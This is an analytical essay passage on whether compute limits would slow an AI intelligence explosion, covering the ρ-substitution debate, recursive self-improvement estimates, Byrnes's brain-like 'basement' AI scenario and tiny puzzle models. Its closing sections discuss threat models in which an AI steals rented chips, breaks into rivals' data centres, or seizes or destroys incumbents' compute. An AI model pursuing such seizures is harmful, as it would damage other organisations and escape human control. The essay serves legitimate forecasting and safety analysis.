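Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour (human and AI), and Y is the pace at which algorithms improve. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 there is no limit to what extra labour can achieve. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and there is a ceiling.

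If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.5, this limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so research could never go more than four times as fast as today. The last column below gives Davidson's ceilings, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
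| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the value of ρ makes little difference. With a thousand times or more, it determines almost everything.

The ceiling is proportional to compute, so it is much lower for a challenger. With a twentieth of the incumbent's compute and ρ = −0.5, a challenger with unlimited AI researchers would reach only a fifth of the incumbent's present pace. With ρ = −0.2, it could reach 1.6 times that pace. A strong bottleneck would keep a leader from getting far ahead, but it would also protect the leader from smaller rivals. A challenger couldn't get unlimited AI researchers anyway, because they run on compute too.

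### The dispute over the bottleneck

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argued that the bottleneck would probably be strong. It admitted that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from a study of American manufacturing. That study had found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that, with this ρ, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today.

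Davidson has several objections to borrowing ρ from factories:

- The studies mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Given longer, firms reorganise to make use of extra workers, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.
- The ratio of labour to capital in those studies varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
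- The studies count additional workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.
- There are many ways to improve AI, including better-designed experiments and better software around existing models. A bottleneck would have to block all of them.

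He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe, because he thinks unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress at least tenfold, which would require ρ to be above about −0.3. This is an intuition, though he says it comes partly from talking to AI researchers about what they would do with so much help. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly slow an explosion until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

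A good reply to the objection about cheaper experiments is that an experiment on a small model may not show how a method will work in a large one, so perhaps only experiments close to frontier size count. Davidson again answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, criticised the formula on different grounds in the discussion under the post. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the only thing holding research back, and companies should be spending an ever smaller share of their budgets on compute, which they plainly are not.

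Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula, but thought a version that counts near-frontier experiments could survive it. If such an experiment takes 1 percent of the compute of a company's largest training run, the number it can afford is

E = 100 × (total compute / compute of the largest run).

A company with five times the compute of its largest training run can run 500 experiments that each use 1% as much compute as that run. If its total compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still run only 500 experiments at that relative size. So compute could grow enormously while the number of these experiments, which is the input that matters, stayed about the same.

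Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but whose staff think at a tenth of human speed and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He guessed that this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers made that much difference up to today's level and almost none beyond it. Davidson replied that the coincidence was possible, since researchers at today's companies say they are short of compute. But he thought this was probably the best argument against the near-frontier version.

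### What data from AI companies show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure ρ directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in the version that used ordinary research compute, but as complements in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier models. So the data don't settle the dispute. The answer depends on whether experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve, which is the same question that divided Davidson and his critics.

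Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, concludes that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how easily AI systems can find the advances that work only at large scale. AI researchers restricted to small models might miss these advances, and so might small teams. However, the transformer showed a gain even in very small models.

Theorists haven't resolved the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, covers only how AI labour replaces human labour in research and leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to future work.

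### Whether research is already accelerating

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a value for ρ. They ask how much more productive research becomes with each improvement in AI, and how much more it would have to become for progress to accelerate on its own, with no growth in human labour or compute. In their model this happens if

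return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

For the first term, they note that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. For the last, they use the relationship between compute and scores on Epoch AI's index, which gives 6.5. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

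They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point, while 15 percent a point would have meant more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By their estimate, self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

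The 9 percent is an average, and they think the true figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have averaged 19 percent a point over that stretch, well above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share doesn't measure productivity, but OpenAI would hardly have increased it so much if the AI weren't useful.

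Even if research did accelerate, a leader could still run into limits. Suppose training requires two kinds of work that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that part to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part.

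A shortage of training compute could also waste good ideas. To illustrate an extreme case of scale-dependent progress, they give the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 achieves nothing more until the company gets more compute. This may be too pessimistic, because developers may have found methods that suit large runs only because they kept buying more chips. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on scale.

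### What seven weeks could be worth

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability and power. The constant-elasticity formula gives a rough idea of how large. Suppose two incumbents have equal compute, one automates its research seven weeks before the other, and algorithms otherwise improve threefold a year, as in the worked example. Seven weeks is the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's index.

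With ρ = −0.5, the leader's research goes at most four times as fast. After seven weeks, its algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's, a gap the rival would need about two months to close at its usual rate of growth. With ρ = −0.2 and research going at its maximum pace, 32 times as fast, the leader's algorithms are almost 100 times as efficient, and the rival would need about 20 months to catch up. That is an upper limit, because it assumes unlimited AI researchers and ideas that never get harder to find. With a thousand times the research labour rather than an unlimited amount, the leader's algorithms would be about four times as efficient, and the rival would need six months to catch up.

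Once the rival automates its own research, it also speeds up, so it is again only about seven weeks behind. During those seven weeks, the leader's system could be ahead of the rival's by what would normally be two to 20 months of progress. The leader might use the time to attack the rival's computers or steal its research, but if it can't stop the rival in seven weeks, the rival will soon have an equally capable system.

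## An idea that would need very little compute

All the developers discussed so far needed a lot of compute to reach the frontier, however good their ideas were. But nearly all were building language models. If a different kind of AI needed hardly any compute, the incumbents' clusters would not protect them from a small team that discovered it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes this case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He defends a version of Yudkowsky's basement scenario. He says most people in his field consider such scenarios extremely unlikely or already refuted.

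### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed them little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with this one design. He takes the brain as proof that there is a fairly simple way to learn almost anything, although nobody yet knows how it works.

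He also thinks language models lack it. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, and he doesn't expect further training to enable them to build a billion-dollar company from scratch without help.

Byrnes argues that a very different algorithm would have its own scaling curve, just as LSTMs and transformers have different ones, so we can infer little about its compute needs from those of language models. He guesses that AI as capable and as fast as a person could run on about one gaming graphics card, and that the same card could train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. He cites 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

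The difference between the curves shows only that the new algorithm could need less compute. The thousandfold figure comes from his views about what the brain computes, which he defends in another essay.

Byrnes also guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of engineering will separate the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence, so a team of 15 would need at most two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, has millions of person-years in the same interval. He thinks the estimates differ because language models became useful early by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything useful.

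He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far above human level. Developers could also make a brain-like AI larger and faster and run many copies of it.

If all this is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Byrnes thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away.

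He held to this view in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, a Doom Debates podcast interview from March 2026. He admitted that, if he had to say, he was surprised by how much language models could do, and he had stopped predicting that they would "plateau". But he still expected them to struggle to build new ideas on other new ideas. He said that millions of them, left in a sealed box for thousands of years, would not invent science as humans did. He again expected the next kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years.

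### Why the incumbents' resources would not matter

The complementarity argument depends on the challenger lacking compute, data and engineers, and needing time to get them. In Byrnes's scenario the challenger already has enough of all three:

- It can train the system on chips it already owns. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100s, which a small company can buy or rent without attracting attention.
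- It doesn't need a huge collection of text, because the system learns more as a child does. Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language of their own without having one to copy.
- It needs a few dozen engineers at most.

Incumbents may also be slow to see the idea's value. In the Doom Debates interview, Byrnes compared language models to aeroplanes and brain-like AI to a rocket. A rocket's heat tiles don't help an aeroplane fly, so aeroplane builders have no reason to care about them. Similarly, he thinks AI companies dismiss research on brain-like AI because it doesn't improve language models.

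In the worked example, the incumbent could match the challenger's private method by using enough compute with the old one. If Byrnes is right about language models, no amount will be enough. The incumbent would have to learn the new method before its extra chips could help.

After training, the new system could also run on chips already installed around the world, if it could rent or steal them. Byrnes expects there to be enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, so the system would not have to wait for new ones. That number is his own estimate, and it assumes that each AI needs only about a gaming card's worth of computing power.

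### How much compute the brain implies

The brain shows that general learning is possible, but not how much compute a computer would need for it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer's essay written when GPT-4 was new, gives a much higher estimate than Byrnes does. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second across its synapses, the connections between neurons, and that a chip might need 10^16 ordinary operations a second to do the same work. Over about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^25 FLOP, and the essay gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26.

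A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime, and said that this much compute cost around $200,000. The table uses the same price per FLOP for the other estimates. The training times assume ten chips running at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Time on ten chips | Comparable training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
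| Byrnes | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 | 10 weeks | A sixteenth of GPT-3 |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 | $200,000 | 3 years | GPT-3 |
| *Contra Yudkowsky*, low | 10^24 | $670,000 | 9 years | A third of DeepSeek-V3 |
| *Contra Yudkowsky*, high | 10^26 | $67 million | 930 years | 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 |

Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require somewhat faster chips or less compute than his thousandfold figure implies. This hardly affects his argument, because even if he is wrong by a factor of 50, a start-up could pay for the run, though it would need to rent more chips to finish reasonably soon. At the top of the range, the project would need as much compute as a frontier language model, and the complementarity argument would apply.

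Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes and a high-end chip's at 100 gigabytes, so it would take a hundred such chips to hold a brain-sized model. A gaming card has even less memory. Byrnes's guess can be right only if a human-level AI can run with far less storage than this estimate for the brain.

The costs in the table also exclude the cost of finding the method, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure did. A human lifetime of learning starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If researchers needed a hundred full-size experiments to find an equally good design, the experiments would cost $1.3 million at Byrnes's estimate and $67 million at the low estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky*. A small company could afford the first, and several of the neolabs could afford the second.

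### Why nobody has found it already

If such a powerful and cheap method existed, one might expect someone to have found it by now, given how much money companies spend on AI research. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. But he points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof might still turn out to be short. He also lists inventions that seem to have come later than they could have:

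- wheels on suitcases
- the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025
- Bitcoin
- arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. They are weaker evidence about what happens once someone finds it. Anyone who sees a suitcase with wheels can copy it, and Bitcoin's inventor published the design. Physicists needed the enormous Manhattan Project to turn the chain reaction into a bomb. None of these ideas gave a small group a lasting advantage, so Byrnes needs another reason to think a new AI algorithm would.

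*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that a much better method is unlikely to exist. Evolution produced many designs over hundreds of millions of years but kept arriving at similar ones, and AI researchers have since rediscovered the same general solution in neural networks. On this view, each further year of smooth progress makes such a method less likely.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a method far better than the brain's. But Byrnes's argument requires only a method about as good as the brain's, and he thinks current AI is still far from that. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the brain's method neural networks already capture, and neither has a way to measure it.

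### Whether a weaker version would come first

Ideas that began on a small scale have usually produced major results only after somebody scaled them up. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but a great deal to turn into GPT-3. If brain-like AI follows the same pattern, a small team might invent it, but it would become powerful only after a large team scaled it up.

Ryan, a commenter on Byrnes's post, made a more specific version of this argument. The first working version of a new method is rarely the most efficient. So he expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

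Suppose the first version needs a thousand times as much compute as the final one. On Byrnes's estimate, the first version would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4, which only a well-equipped developer could supply. If the method then became three times as efficient each year, like language models in the worked example, it would take more than six years to fit on the small team's chips. If it became ten times as efficient each year, it would still take three years.

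Byrnes expects a less gradual start. He thinks developers will have almost finished building a brain-like AI before it can do anything that existing AI can't. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models have become more efficient through many gradual improvements because they rely on data and compute, so brain-like AI wouldn't need a similar series of improvements.

Another commenter replied that evolution works in small steps, each of which usually has to be useful, so a partial version of the brain's algorithm ought to be useful too. The genome has room for, say, twenty innovations, each of which might be hard to find. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Both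 arguments seem reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether researchers copy the brain or reinvent it step by step.

AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than he suggests. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's chips and played far more games than a human expert could in a lifetime. Ryan estimated from a closely related program that going from skilled human to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP by that range gives 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is from about twice the training compute of GPT-3 to nearly twice that of DeepSeek-V3. A start-up could still pay for this, but it would need more than a few chips that nobody notices.

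Ryan's argument also has a weak point, because an incumbent will scale up an early version only if it knows the version exists and thinks it is promising. If the team works in secret, or its results look unimpressive, the incumbent may never try. But Byrnes expects brain-like AI to come through researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. In that case, incumbents could read about most of the pieces before anyone puts them together.

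### Two tiny models that solve puzzles

In 2025 two very small models did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original, ARC-AGI-1.

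Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and a design inspired by the brain, in which two small networks alternate and one updates its internal state more often than the other. They reported that it scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. ARC Prize then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The brain-inspired arrangement made little difference, since an ordinary model with a single pass scored 35.7 percent and HRM scored 39.0 percent in the same comparison. Most of the gain came from letting the model correct its answer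 repeatedly during training, which raised its score from 19 to 39 percent.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, turned this into a simpler and better design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal and is the paper's only author. TRM has one network with two layers and keeps track of three things: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and its working notes z. It then improves the answer as follows:

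1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and the previous z.
2. It uses the new z to revise y.
3. It does both steps three times in all, which completes one round of improvement.
4. It starts the next round from the latest y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

Each round uses the network 7 × 3 = 21 times, so 16 rounds use it 336 times. The network has two layers, so this is like passing the puzzle through 672 layers, compared with 384 for HRM. TRM needs few parameters because it reuses them so often, but it takes more compute to run than the parameter count alone suggests.

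During training, the model learns from its errors at the end of every round. To save memory, HRM adjusted its parameters using only the last two steps of each pass. TRM learns from the last full cycle of seven steps. On a set of very hard sudokus, this change alone raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. HRM scored 55.0 percent.

TRM has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1, and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that this beat most language models, including R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Her paper won first prize among the papers in that year's ARC Prize contest, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The top score in the contest itself was 24.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC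 Prize's results page.

### What the tiny models can't do

TRM solves puzzles on small grids, and a separately trained version solves sudokus, but neither can hold a conversation or write a program. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes TRM's results partly to heavy use of altered copies of the training puzzles and to combining many attempts at each answer.

*How to Train Your HRM* explains that HRM also needs training on the test puzzles' own examples, because every puzzle has a new rule. ARC Prize found that the skills HRM learned on other puzzles helped it little. HRM is far from having the brain's ability to pick up new subjects, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

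Large models soon did much better on the same tests. By July 2026, one had scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, nine months after TRM scored 8 percent. TRM's score might be lower on hidden puzzles, as HRM's was. So one researcher's idea beat far larger models on a narrow test, but the lead lasted less than a year. No public evidence shows whether large developers used her method, and they may have overtaken it in other ways.

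When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in TRM and shortened the cycles to compensate, accuracy on the sudokus fell from 87.4 to 79.5 percent, because the larger network overfitted the 1,000 training examples. An incumbent would have gained nothing by simply making the network bigger, at least without more data, so some ideas do help a small developer as much as a large one.

The TRM case is weak evidence about Byrnes's prediction, since he never claimed that a model like TRM was close to the brain's algorithm. He expects that, until shortly before such an algorithm becomes dangerous, it will look like an obscure research topic that beats a few benchmarks. TRM fits that description, but so do many ideas that lead nowhere.

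HRM shows how fast a published idea can spread when it takes little compute to test. ARC Prize worked out which parts of HRM mattered within ten weeks, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had a better version within four months. By January 2026, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) had raised a modified HRM's score on the hard sudokus to 96.9 percent, well above TRM's. Nobody needed a large cluster to try these methods, so HRM's inventors did not stay ahead for long.

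### More chips would still mean more copies

Even if brain-like AI runs on one chip, a developer with more chips can run more copies of it. A team with ten chips might run ten artificial researchers, while xAI could run 200,000 on the chips it had in early 2025. Once the incumbents learned the method, they would again gain the most from it.

But they would have to learn it before the first team had made decisive use of it. Hanson made a similar exception for brain emulation.

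Suppose the first team starts with ten chips, doubles that number every d days, and wants to match an incumbent's 200,000. It needs a 20,000-fold increase, so

time to match = d × log2(20,000) = 14.3 × d days.

The first team needs about 14 months to catch up with the incumbent if it doubles its chips every month, or 100 days if it doubles them every week. The incumbent only has to learn the method and train its own system. If that takes four months, as it took Jolicoeur-Martineau to improve on HRM, the first team must double its chips about every eight days to catch up by then. If the secret lasts two years, doubling every seven weeks is enough.

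A low compute requirement helps the first team, but it also helps anyone who copies the algorithm. A frontier language model takes months to train on a huge cluster, so a rival that learns how to build one still faces a delay. On Byrnes's figures, a rival could train a brain-like AI in a few weeks on chips it already owns. The first team's lead would therefore depend almost entirely on secrecy, and a single employee could end it by leaving and telling a rival how the algorithm works.

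Growing that fast would also be expensive. Renting 200,000 chips at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour costs $9.6 million a day, so the team's AI would have to earn that money or steal the chips. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimated that only about a tenth of high-end chips were available to rent at any time, and noted that the owners of the largest systems monitor them closely.

Byrnes thinks an AI much smarter than people would find ways around these limits. The first AI to steal some chips could use them to become more capable and then steal more. The first team's AI might not need to match the incumbents if it could break into their data centres and take control of their large stocks of chips or destroy them.

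Defenders can use AI too, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, so the easiest ways to steal chips may be gone by the time brain-like AI arrives. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence would find opportunities that weaker systems missed. If he is right, even a few weeks of secrecy could be enough. But if the new AI is at first only about as good as a skilled human, ten copies of it will not overpower the rest of the world before somebody with 200,000 chips learns to build it.
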